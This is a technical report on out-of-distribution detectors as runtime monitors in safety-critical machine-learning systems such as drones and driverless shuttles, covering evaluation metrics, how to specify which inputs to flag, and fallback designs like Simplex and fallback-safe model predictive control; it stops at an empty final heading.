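# Out-of-distribution detectors as components of robust systems

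## What an out-of-distribution detector does in a larger system

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector checks the inputs of a machine-learning model while the model is in use. It scores how unfamiliar each input is compared with the model's training data and flags any input whose score passes a threshold. Detectors are needed because most classifiers cannot answer "none of the above". *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) describes a classifier for certain skin lesions that, once a clinic adopts it, receives images of a different skin condition or of no lesion at all. The classifier still returns one of the lesions it knows, quite possibly with high confidence. A detector doesn't change how well the classifier identifies lesions, but it lets the rest of the system treat a flagged image differently. Whether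 that helps depends on what the rest of the system then does.

### One image through four parts

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses an imaginary delivery drone to explain how unfamiliar inputs affect a robot. Suppose the camera on such a drone captures an image of a tethered advertising balloon, and no picture in the training data contained one.

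1. The monitored model is the vision model that lists the obstacles in each image. It has no class for balloons, and its list comes back empty.
2. The OOD detector receives the same image, or the values that the vision model computed from it on the way to an answer, and returns a score of, say, 0.8. The threshold is 0.6, so the detector flags the image.
3. The routing rule determines what follows. An unflagged image would have gone on to the flight planner together with the vision model's list of obstacles. A flagged image triggers a fallback, and the rule may pick among several fallbacks according to altitude or what lies below.
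4. The fallback takes over from the vision model. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the drone land or carry on in a degraded state. In other systems the fallback is a person, a simpler controller or another model.

The detector, the rule and the fallback can each fail. The detector may give the balloon a low score. The rule may pass the flag to an operator who needs ten seconds to respond when the drone has only two. The fallback also has its own hazards, and Sinha and colleagues give the example of landing on a busy road with limited sensing.

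Some systems can reject an unfamiliar input with little harm. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier that rejects selfies uploaded by users. The drone must still act after rejecting an input. As Sinha and colleagues write, "A robot must always choose an action", and hovering is an action too. They add that some errors matter more than others. If the vision model overlooks an unknown species of bird far away, a collision is less likely than if it overlooks a nearby tree.

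Designers can build the detector into the monitored model or put it outside. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls the first design a filter and the second a wrapper. A filter computes its score from the model's own features. This is efficient, but it ties the detector's performance closely to the model's. If those features carry no trace of an unfamiliar object, the score can't reveal it. A wrapper is a separate algorithm around the model. It can provide an independent assessment, but Hodge and colleagues warn that wrappers often suit only one model, so replacing the model may mean replacing the wrapper. In both designs, the detector is a kind of runtime monitor, a component that checks a model while the system operates. Other runtime monitors check the sensors, the response time or the model's outputs.

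### Two ways for inputs to become unfamiliar

Statisticians treat training data as a sample from a probability distribution p(x, y), where x is an input and y its correct answer. An input is in-distribution if it is a new draw from that distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from somewhere else. This definition is hard to apply in practice because we observe only the sample, not the distribution. Sinha and colleagues note that the field has no generally agreed, precise definition of OOD data.

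Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look or how often they occur that leaves the correct answer for each input the same, so p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. For example, a vision model trained on daytime photographs may be used at night, when pedestrians look different but should still be labeled as pedestrians. Semantic shift is a change in content, such as a photograph of a bicycle given to a model that never learned that class. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes, so a photograph of a bicycle at night would be shifted along both.

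Under covariate shift, the right answer is still among the model's possible outputs, and a good model may find it, so flagging the input may throw away a correct prediction. When the object belongs to a new class, none of the model's possible outputs is right. Hodge and colleagues therefore say that a vehicle may need to handle a blurred road sign differently from a kind of sign it has never encountered.

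Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift at all. Yang and colleagues report that most work on OOD detection aims to find new content and leaves the model itself to cope with changed appearance. They make an exception for high-risk tasks such as medical image classification, where designers may want predictions only on inputs that closely match the training data. In practice, detectors do not separate new content from changed appearance very well. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading methods relied mostly on changed appearance even when they were meant to find new content, and that they could easily flag familiar objects that only looked different.

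The terminology is also unsettled. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reserves "semantic shift" for new classes, while *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses it for a change in the relation between input and correct answer, which Hodge and colleagues call concept shift. For example, if a road authority gives an existing sign a new meaning, the sign still looks the same, so a detector that sees only the image can't detect the change.

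Sinha and colleagues point out that a model can fail even on inputs from the distribution it learned from, if those inputs are rare and the finite training sample hardly covered them. Designers therefore also work with two other boundaries. The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions under which the system should work, and the model scope is the set of inputs on which the model is correct.

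### A robust model and a robust system

A robust model stays correct when its inputs change. A robust system stays safe when its inputs change, and one way to achieve that is to stop using the model. Either can exist without the other:

- The vision model finds every power line at dusk, but the detector flags the dim images and the fallback lands the drone in traffic.
- The vision model misses power lines at dusk, but the detector flags the dim images and the fallback lands the drone on an empty roof.

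The first drone is dangerous despite its robust model, while the second has a poor model but is safe, at least at dusk. The detector behaves identically in both drones, so its test results alone cannot show whether a system is adequate. To stay safe, the second drone gives up all deliveries after sunset. Engineers call this loss of useful operation the availability cost, and it would be greatest in a system that flagged every input.

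### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector gives each input a numerical score and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. In most of what follows, a higher score means a less familiar input, but some methods score familiarity instead, so the detector flags low values. A missed detection is an input that the detector should flag under the specification but doesn't. A false alarm is a flag on an input that it should accept. Benchmarks usually have no specification. Instead, they mix a familiar dataset with an unfamiliar one, and the detector should flag only the images from the unfamiliar one.

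A detector might give five in-distribution images scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and two OOD images scores of 0.5 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.4 catches both OOD images but also flags one of the five in-distribution images. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes that false alarm but misses one of the two OOD images. No threshold classifies all seven correctly, because one in-distribution image scores higher (0.6) than one of the OOD images (0.5).

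The most common summary of such a detector's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves through all its values. AUROC equals the chance that a random OOD input scores as more unfamiliar than a random in-distribution input. The seven images, two OOD and five in-distribution, form ten such pairs. The OOD image at 0.9 scores higher than all five in-distribution images and the one at 0.5 scores higher than four, so the AUROC is 90%. Random scores would give 50% and perfect ordering 100%.

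A builder who needs to know how many OOD inputs a detector will miss needs an error rate at a stated operating point, because a detector with an AUROC of about 90% can still miss about half of them. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a detector introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With photographs of house numbers as the OOD images, the AUROC was 89.9%. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, ODIN missed 51% of the house numbers. At the same threshold, it missed only 4.3% of the images from another collection, Tiny ImageNet.

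The usual figure is the false-alarm rate at a fixed detection rate, often 95%. Evaluators set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs, then measure the fraction of in-distribution inputs it also flags. The standard name, "FPR at 95% TPR" (the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate), has two meanings because papers differ on which class they call positive.

| Class called "positive" | What "FPR at 95% TPR" measures | Example |
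|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Share of OOD inputs missed when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs | Liang and colleagues |
| OOD | Share of in-distribution inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs | Humblot-Renaux and colleagues |

So when Liang and colleagues report that ODIN cut this rate from 34.7% to 4.3% on one pair of datasets, they mean missed detections, not false alarms. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found that papers citing one another switch between the two versions without saying so. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) reports the second quantity as a false-negative rate and notes that an earlier paper had called it a false-positive rate. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) both treat in-distribution inputs as positive.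 Neither convention is standard, though, so it is safer to say in words what the rate measures.

AUROC stays the same if one swaps the positive and negative classes and reverses the sign of the score, because the higher-scoring input in each pair is still the positive one whenever it was before, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, can change because precision, the share of inputs labelled positive that really are positive, depends on how common the positive class is. In their test of CIFAR-10 photographs against pictures of scenes, the AUROC was 95% under either convention, while the AUPR was 89% with in-distribution images as positive and 97% with OOD images as positive. Random scores would have given AUPRs of 33% and 67%, respectively.

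AUROC also ignores how far apart the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs are. Two detectors can both reach 100% even if one leaves a wide gap between the two groups and the other leaves hardly any, so that a small error in its threshold causes many mistakes. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose another measure, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It rescales scores to run from 0 to 1, plots the false-alarm rate and the missed-detection rate against the threshold, and averages the areas under the two curves. Lower is better, and zero means that every familiar input scored 0 and every unfamiliar one scored 1. They acknowledge as weaknesses that AUTC weighs both errors equally and that merely transforming the scores changes it.

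### From the reject option to the whole system

The idea that a machine should sometimes decline to answer, known as the reject option, predates neural-network detectors by decades. Chow (1957), in a paper on machines that read printed characters, assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection. The reject option is useful when a refusal does less harm than a mistake. *Learning with Rejection* gives examples such as ordering another medical test or passing a telephone caller to a human agent.

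Chow's 1957 paper assumed that the character styles and noise statistics were known. A machine built on that assumption can reject a smudge that might be an O or a Q, but it was not designed for a letter from an alphabet outside those statistics. OOD detection addresses this second case.

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced the modern field's baseline, which uses the probability that a classifier assigns to its top class as a score for how familiar an input is. The probability is misleading if taken at face value, since a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But genuine digits tended to score even higher, and the AUROC for telling digits from noise was 90%. The method worked much less well when unfamiliar inputs resembled familiar ones. For a model that labelled parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC for telling newspaper text from weblog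 text was 61%, not far above chance.

These experiments scored a detector on its own, against a fixed set of test inputs. Sinha and colleagues argued in 2022 that this is the wrong unit of analysis for robots, and that designers should look at how errors affect planning and control over a series of inputs. When a drone flies at night, one dark image follows another, so errors that look sporadic in a shuffled test set may occur in a row, and the designer has to know how many consecutive misses the drone can survive. Sinha and colleagues described certifiably joining monitors to fallbacks in complex systems as "broadly understudied".

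Safety engineers now address this question at the start of a project. Hodge and colleagues want the system specification to include requirements for the detector, with a false-positive rate at a stated true-positive rate rather than a general request for "a robust OOD detector". They also want an architecture that can route decisions in real time. The target rate means little until the designers have specified which inputs the detector should flag.

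## Deciding which inputs the detector must flag

A specification can require the detector to flag inputs from outside the conditions the system was built for, inputs unlike the training data, or inputs on which the monitored model gives a wrong answer. These targets overlap, but a detector that meets one perfectly can still do badly on the others.

### Three possible targets

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) quotes the European aviation regulator EASA's definition of the operational design domain (ODD), which covers "environmental, geographical, and/or time-of-day restrictions". People write the ODD in advance, so it doesn't depend on any particular model. In 2026 a UN vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road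 for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft rules required manufacturers to describe an ODD's geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and traffic, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Nobody writes down the training distribution, so the training sample is the only guide to where it ends.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines the model scope as D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where f(x) is the model's answer to input x and Ω(x) is the correct one. Each model has its own scope, so retraining the model changes which inputs the detector must flag. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) instead calls an input "out-of-model-scope" if it fails to activate the internal features that the model relies on,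 even if the answer is right. From here on, this report uses the 2022 definition.

Hodge and colleagues illustrate the differences with a traffic-sign detector in a car built for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the model may not learn it because so few training images show it. The model may also fail to learn a sign that the data cover well, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. The last two rows of the table extend the example to signs that the model reads correctly.

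| Sign | Inside the ODD? | Inside the training distribution? | Does the model read it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese sign | No | No | No |
| Rare European sign | Yes | Barely | Probably not |
| Common sign that the model failed to learn | Yes | Yes | No |
| Common sign at night, after training on daytime images | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stop sign in Hamburg, if the ODD is limited to Munich | No | Yes | Yes |

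The Munich limit comes from *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* by Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), who point out that a standard detector is unlikely to tell from an image whether the car is in Munich or another German city. A satellite receiver could tell easily. The last row also shows that the training distribution need not lie inside the ODD. For example, Dario and colleagues found that about 36% of the images in one training set for runway detection lay outside the ODD they had defined.

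Cheng and colleagues turn two of the targets into requirements on the set of inputs that the detector accepts. That set must lie inside the ODD and inside the set of inputs on which the model is certain. Engineers can check the two requirements separately, because neither depends on how the ODD and the "certain" set overlap. A model's own confidence is a poor guide to certainty, so Cheng and colleagues suggest checking whether its answer is correct and stays the same under small random changes to the input. A detector that flags everything would satisfy both requirements because it accepts nothing, so the specification must also limit false alarms.

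### What a perfect OOD detector misses

Many papers on runtime monitoring have tested detectors on whether they flag inputs from outside the training distribution, assuming that a model does well on inputs like its training data and badly on others. Guérin and colleagues challenged this practice in a 2023 AAAI paper, arguing that unfamiliarity is a poor proxy for model error.

Deciding what to flag is difficult partly because there is no clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs in steps and measured a neural network's accuracy at each step. Accuracy fell from 0.937 on the original images to 0.804, 0.552 and then 0.379. After the first step, the network had lost about 13 percentage points but still classified four in five images correctly, so it is unclear whether a detector should flag those images. Whoever builds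 the test must choose where unfamiliar brightness begins. New classes give a clearer boundary, since a picture of a dinosaur has no correct label in CIFAR-10, but even that boundary can be unclear because a badly corrupted picture of a dog may no longer count as a dog.

One could call a set of images OOD when the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. Guérin and colleagues consider this definition unambiguous, but it depends on the model and applies to sets of images, not single inputs.

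They then asked what would happen if the boundary problem went away and someone built a perfect OOD detector. They could simulate one without building anything, because each test image already carried a label saying whether it came from the familiar dataset or the unfamiliar one. The simulated detector simply returned that label. They used three familiar datasets and paired each with nine unfamiliar ones:

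- three datasets of new classes;
- three altered versions of the familiar images, with changed brightness, blur or coarser pixels;
- three sets of adversarial images, which an attacker has changed slightly to make the model fail.

This gave 27 datasets, and testing two network designs on each gave 54 experiments. Recall was the share of the model's errors that the perfect detector flagged. Median recall was below 0.93 in the 18 experiments with new classes, so the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of those experiments. All the missed errors were on familiar images. Recall was even lower for altered and adversarial images.

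Precision, the share of flagged inputs on which the model was wrong, was 1 by definition for new classes, since none of the model's labels fits them. For the other two kinds it was well below 1, so the perfect detector discarded many correct answers.

The recall figure shouldn't be applied to a real system, because it depends on the share of unfamiliar inputs in the test. Where new classes are rare, it greatly overstates the share of errors a detector would catch. Suppose a model errs on 6.3% of familiar images, as in the brightness example, and on every image of a new class. In a test with 1,000 images of each kind, it makes 1,063 errors, and a perfect OOD detector catches 1,000 of them, or 94%. If only 10 inputs in every 1,000 belong to a new class, the model makes about 62 errors on familiar images and 10 on new ones, so the same detector catches only 14% of the errors.

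Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors across the 54 experiments and found that the ranking changed with the target. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the feature values seen in training and flags anything outside them, clearly had the highest recall for model errors but did not stand out at finding OOD images. The choice of target also affects how to build the detector. If the aim is to catch errors, it makes little sense to count training images that the model gets wrong as examples of safe inputs. When Guérin and colleagues left those images out, the average recall of Outside-the-Box rose from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no change in precision.

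One study concluded that researchers should judge monitors by the model errors they catch. This doesn't require defining where the training distribution ends, and it is easy to compute on any labelled test set. The study still recommended including unfamiliar images in the tests, but counting a flag as correct only if the model got the image wrong.

### Should a detector flag unfamiliarity or error?

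Other researchers also use the model's behaviour to define which inputs should be flagged. As an alternative to their main definition, Yang and colleagues describe OOD inputs as those to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes a criterion by Averly and Chao that uses the model's prediction results to decide whether an input is OOD, both for new content and for changed appearance. *TrustLoRA* (2025) defines the task as accepting correctly classified inputs from known classes and rejecting everything else.

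Tests on photographs suggest that a detector designed to flag unfamiliar inputs also rejects some that the model classifies correctly. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) set the thresholds of seven detectors so that each rejected 75% of images from new classes, then counted how many correctly classified images they also rejected. All seven rejected significantly more of these images when the familiar objects had changed in appearance. Detectors designed to flag errors also have trouble with such changes, which make a model's mistakes harder to separate from its correct answers, as *TrustLoRA* found with a network trained on CIFAR-10.

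Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, arguing that most OOD detectors don't measure unfamiliarity. These detectors use either a trained classifier's features or its uncertainty about which label to choose. But a classifier trained only on cats and dogs learns the features that distinguish them, and if an airplane happens to have some of those features, the classifier confidently labels it a cat or a dog. In one demonstration, Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so it produced very similar features for both, and a detector that measured distance from the training features reached an AUROC of only 0.537, barely above chance.

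Li and colleagues want designers to choose deliberately between coping with a change and detecting it. A hospital that buys a new scanner probably wants a model that can read the new images, not one that flags them all. Training for detection can also make a model less accurate. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain on a large collection of outlier images, a common way to improve detection, its accuracy on familiar objects with a changed appearance fell by more than 10%.

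Dario and colleagues replied to the 2023 argument in April 2026. Three of the four authors of the earlier paper are among them, so this is largely the same group refining its own position. They keep all three targets and give each a separate threat and a separate kind of monitor:

- An ODD monitor looks for operating conditions that the specification excludes. It may read any sensor, and it usually works by fixed rules, which engineers can verify.
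- An OOD monitor looks for inputs that the ODD allows but the training data did not cover. It may read only the input and information about the input, such as the brightness of an image or the time of day.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that the model has failed on an input. It reads the model's internal features or its outputs.

Under this scheme, most of what the literature calls OOD detectors are out-of-model-scope monitors, because they depend on the model. Dario and colleagues give two reasons for separating OOD detectors from these monitors. When a detector uses the model's features, an engineer can't tell whether a flagged input was unusual or the model processed an ordinary input incorrectly. Such a detector is also sensitive to whatever disturbs the model, and in their experiment with corrupted runway images it nearly always caught fewer errors than a detector that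 measured simple properties of the image. They recommend filtering out clearly unfamiliar inputs before the model runs and leaving finer decisions to the monitor.

Separation alone doesn't guarantee independence, though.

 

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 detectors on images that contained foreign objects such as ink marks. In photographs of skin lesions, which are reddish, most detectors found red marks more easily than black or green ones. For detectors that used the model's hidden layers, AUROC was on average 7.1 percentage points lower when the mark and lesion differed in colour. For five detectors that did not use the model, the average drop was 6.8 points, though it varied widely. Detectors that used the model's output or the layer just before it lost only 1.5 points, but they were weak to begin with. The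 misses matter because black ink lowered the lesion classifier's accuracy by 9 points.

The two positions are closer than they look. Dario and colleagues still score every monitor by the model errors it catches, as Guérin and colleagues asked, but add a division of labour. Nobody knows the correct answer when the detector must decide, so the detector can't observe an error directly and has to rely on signals that tend to accompany errors, such as unfamiliarity or an excluded operating condition.

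The operational design domain (ODD) is the only target for which scoring a detector by the model's errors is too narrow. If a car approved only for Munich reads a stop sign correctly in Hamburg, an error-based score treats the detector's flag as a false alarm. The specification should require that flag whether or not the model is right because, as Hodge and colleagues point out, nobody can assume the safety guarantees hold outside the ODD.

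### Writing the requirement

Designers can turn these distinctions into a requirement in four steps.

1. **List the hazards.** For each one, describe how a wrong or missing answer from the model could contribute to harm.
2. **Assign each hazard to a target.** Decide whether it arises outside the ODD, outside the training distribution or on familiar inputs that the model gets wrong. If better training data would let the model cope, that may be preferable to a flag.
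3. **Name the signal that can reveal it.** The signal may have to come from a sensor that the model doesn't use. If no signal exists, the detector can't handle the hazard, and the designers must narrow the ODD or add a safeguard elsewhere.
4. **State the tolerable rates of misses and false alarms.** Say what each rate counts, whether images, encounters or hours of operation.

The tolerable rates should come from the risk analysis of the whole system. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which concerns a model that finds cars in laser-scanner data, has the vehicle manufacturer supply the frequency of each condition on the road and an error limit derived from the share of risk allocated to the model. It also requires the system to report a minimum share of real cars to the motion planner, because otherwise the system could meet the error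 limit by discarding nearly every detection. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) gives an example of such a pair of targets for a network that labels the pixels of road images. The network's risk may not exceed 15%, and it must still give an answer for at least 50% of pixels, a share called coverage. Both numbers are illustrative assumptions.

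The following example, including its numbers, is invented. A driverless shuttle carries staff between a hospital's buildings at up to 15 km/h. Its vision model lists the people and obstacles in each camera image. The ODD covers the campus roads in daylight with visibility of at least 100 metres.

| Hazard | Target | Signal | Tolerable misses | Needless stops per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shuttle leaves the campus roads | Outside the ODD | Satellite position compared with a map | 1 in 1,000 departures | 1 |
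| Fog cuts visibility below 100 metres | Outside the ODD | Visibility sensor beside the road | 1 in 100 foggy spells | 1 |
| Low sun washes out the image and the model overlooks a person | Outside the training distribution | Brightness and contrast of the raw image | 1 in 20 oversights | 4 |
| The model overlooks a porter pushing a bed, which no training image shows | Outside the training distribution | Laser-scanner outline unlike any in the training recordings | 1 in 50 oversights | 2 |
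| The model loses sight of an ordinary pedestrian | Outside the model scope | A person who vanishes from the model's list between images | 1 in 10 losses | 2 |

The designers expect 400 encounters a year with a person on the road in low sun. In trials, the model overlooked the person in 5% of such encounters. At that rate, it would overlook 20 people a year. Under the risk analysis, only one of these oversights a year may go unflagged, so the detector may miss at most 1 in 20. If the model overlooked only 2% of people in low sun, there would be 8 oversights a year and the detector could miss 1 in 8.

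Together, the false-alarm limits allow ten needless stops a month. The camera takes 10 images a second for 10 hours a day, which is 360,000 images a day or 10.8 million in a 30-day month. If each false alarm stopped the shuttle, the detectors together could wrongly flag only about one image in a million. At the 5% false-alarm rate common in benchmarks, they would wrongly flag 18,000 images a day.

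The definition of a miss also differs between rows. In the two ODD rows, every unflagged departure or foggy spell is a miss, even if the model detected everyone on the road. In the other three, only unflagged model errors are misses, and stopping for an image that the model got right counts against the false-alarm allowance.

The table's last row covers people who vanish from the model's list, but it misses ordinary pedestrians whom the model never lists. The designers need another entry for them, with a signal from outside the camera. The laser-scanner entry also needs more work, because a detector that learns which outlines are normal is itself a machine-learning model. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) leaves learned detectors out of its method because each would have to be trained and assured separately and would need its own ODD.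 In the ODD for the shuttle's detector, the designers would have to state how much rain the laser scanner can tolerate before its outlines become unreliable.

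## Deciding what happens to a flagged input

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, reports that most studies of monitors don't investigate how a system should respond once an input is flagged. Designers have to work out the response themselves, and one response rarely suits every flag.

### Six responses

Designers can choose among six basic responses or use several in sequence.

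| Response | Safe when | Time it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the input and wait for the next | The system can do without a fresh answer for a moment | One or more sensor periods | The next input will be better |
| Gather more data | The system can slow down or look again without creating a new danger | A fraction of a second for another image, days for another medical test | More detail will settle the question |
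| Use a second sensor or model | The substitute works in the conditions that caused the flag | Almost none if it is already running | It fails on different inputs from the first |
| Hand over to a simpler, verified controller | The controller can still bring the system to safety | The switching delay plus the recovery itself | The controller can work without the flagged model |
| Ask a person | The system stays safe until the answer arrives | Seconds to days | Someone is free and can judge the case from what they receive |
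| Stop | Standing still is safe in that place | The time to brake or land | The path to the stopping place is clear |

Discarding an input does little harm if the next one arrives soon and is different. The hospital shuttle travels at most 0.42 metres between camera images, so it can do without one. But low sun that spoils one image will probably spoil the next fifty. Designers therefore need to limit consecutive discards, after which the system must respond another way.

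The system can get more data from a higher-resolution sensor, which may be too slow or use too much power to run all the time. The survey also describes software that repairs images with known defects, for example by removing haze. A model could also give a less specific answer, such as "vehicle" when it can't distinguish a car from a truck, which may be all a planner needs to avoid a collision.

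A second sensor is most useful for checking an object's position and shape. A laser scanner can confirm that something is standing in the road, but simple sensor signals are little help in identifying it. A second neural network can identify the object, but if it was trained on the same images as the first, it probably lacks examples of the same kinds of objects.

Simple controllers are attractive because engineers can verify them. But they are hard to design for robots that depend on vision, because the controller must still find out where things are. According to the survey, complex systems often fall back on a human driver or emergency braking instead. It also describes the risks of both options: handing control to a human is hazardous when the situation requires a fast reaction, and emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway.

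Discarding the model's answer therefore doesn't make a moving system safe. If the delivery drone discards the vision model's list of obstacles, its planner still needs one. The planner would treat an empty list as clear air, and the previous list becomes less accurate as the drone flies.

The fallback must also work without the component whose output is in doubt. Suppose low sun washes out the shuttle's camera image and the fallback is to drive slowly around the obstacles on the vision model's list. If the model has overlooked a person in the shuttle's path, the shuttle will still hit them, though at a lower speed. Sinha and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that fallbacks may need redundant equipment or other sources of information.

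### An untrusted controller, a trusted one and a switch

Control engineers have a standard design for using a component that they can't verify. The Simplex architecture has three parts:

- a complex controller that performs well but comes with no guarantee;
- a safety controller that is simple enough to verify;
- a decision module, or switch, that normally passes on the complex controller's commands but changes to the safety controller when danger approaches.

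*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safety controller is a predefined manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. *S3A* (2012) reports that engineers had also used Simplex in pacemakers and a fleet of remote-controlled cars.

Simplex is appealing because engineers don't have to prove anything about the complex controller. They prove that the safety controller and the switch work, and that proof covers the whole system. But both parts have to be running, and *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a fault in the operating system can crash either of them and leave the machine unprotected. *S3A* describes a version that puts both parts on a separate chip.

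The system must switch to the safety controller while that controller can still recover, which may be well before anything looks wrong. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) distinguishes three nested sets of states, T ⊆ R ⊆ S. S contains every safe state. R, the recoverable set, contains the states from which the safety controller can restore normal conditions without leaving S. T contains the states in which the monitor raises no alarm. According to the paper, confusing R with S is a common error, and a monitor that waits until the system is outside R always acts too late.

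The hospital shuttle shows the difference. Suppose its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second. From 15 km/h, or 4.2 metres per second, it needs 4.3 metres to stop. If a person is standing 3 metres ahead, the shuttle is still in S because it has hit nobody, but it is outside R because it will hit the person at about 8 km/h even if it brakes at once. If the detector and brakes together take half a second to respond, the shuttle travels another 2.1 metres, so the detector must flag the input while the person is at least 6.4 metres away.

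The switch also needs a margin for the time between its checks. In *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots, the switch changes controllers when the system could leave the safe region in less than 2Δ, where Δ is the longest time between checks. In the worst case, the system crosses this threshold just after a check and the next check comes Δ later, which leaves another Δ for the safety controller to take over.

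Calculating the recoverable set exactly is difficult. The switch may act too late if engineers overestimate the set, and it acts too early, interrupting useful operation, if they underestimate it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces early switching by doing the hard calculations in advance and combining the results for the current conditions while the robot runs. The switch can also choose among several safety controllers. It took 0.028 milliseconds to decide on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case, which is less than a tenth of the robot's control period.

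Simplex, which switches to a second controller, was chosen over two alternatives. A safety filter keeps the original controller and corrects each unsafe command, but near the edge of the safe set the correction can turn on and off rapidly and wear out the motors. A blend mixes the commands of both controllers, which makes the transition smoother, but the commands can cancel each other out and the mixture is harder to prove safe.

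A traditional Simplex switch needs a reliable estimate of the system's physical state to compare with the recoverable set. If the vision model supplies the distance to the nearest person and its input is flagged as OOD, the switch no longer has a reliable distance to use in that comparison.

### Planning so that a fallback is always within reach

In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) prepare the fallback while the vision model still works. They use model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

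1. Engineers set a bound on the error of the vision model's estimate of the robot's state, such as its position. A larger error counts as a fault. A generous bound makes the robot more cautious in normal operation because the planner must allow for larger errors, while a tight bound triggers the fallback more often.
2. Engineers identify a recovery set, X_R, in which the robot can remain safe without vision. A recovery policy π_R chooses actions using only g(x), the measurements that stay reliable when vision fails. If f gives the next state, the requirement is f(x, π_R(g(x)), w) ∈ X_R for every state x in X_R and every expected disturbance w, such as wind. A drone that has landed in a field with its motors off meets this requirement.
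3. At each time step, the controller makes a normal plan and a fallback plan. The fallback plan must keep the robot safe and bring it into the recovery set within T + 1 steps, whatever the disturbance and whatever the vision error within the bound. Both plans must begin with the same action. The robot can then take that action before the next image arrives, and the rest of the fallback plan will still be valid if that image causes a fault.
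4. If the monitor raises an alarm, the robot follows the fallback plan from the previous step, because the new estimate is too unreliable for making another. Once the robot is in the recovery set, the recovery policy takes over.

The third step changes how the robot behaves even when nothing is wrong. It may have to slow down or take a longer route because the fastest one has no safe exit.

The monitor is an OOD detector whose threshold comes from conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses recorded faults. The resulting guarantee applies to a whole run of limited length:

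P(the robot stays safe) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − TV

Here δ is a risk level that the engineers choose and n is the number of recorded faults. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the faults in operation differ from the recorded ones, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. Even if TV is 0, the engineers need more than 19 recorded faults to guarantee a total risk of 5% with a monitor that doesn't flag everything, and more than 999 to guarantee 0.1%.

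The guarantee doesn't require a good detector. A poor one raises more false alarms, but the bound still holds. It does require that:

- the engineers know how the robot moves and how large the disturbances can be;
- the measurements used by the fallback are always accurate;
- a valid fallback plan exists at the start;
- the recorded faults resemble those that will occur in use.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet for unfamiliar inputs. Sinha and colleagues consider a system about to enter a new setting that engineers can sample first, such as an aircraft trained on American runways that will now use European ones. If a fault is unlike anything in those samples, TV could be large, and nobody can measure it in advance.

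### What the simulations showed

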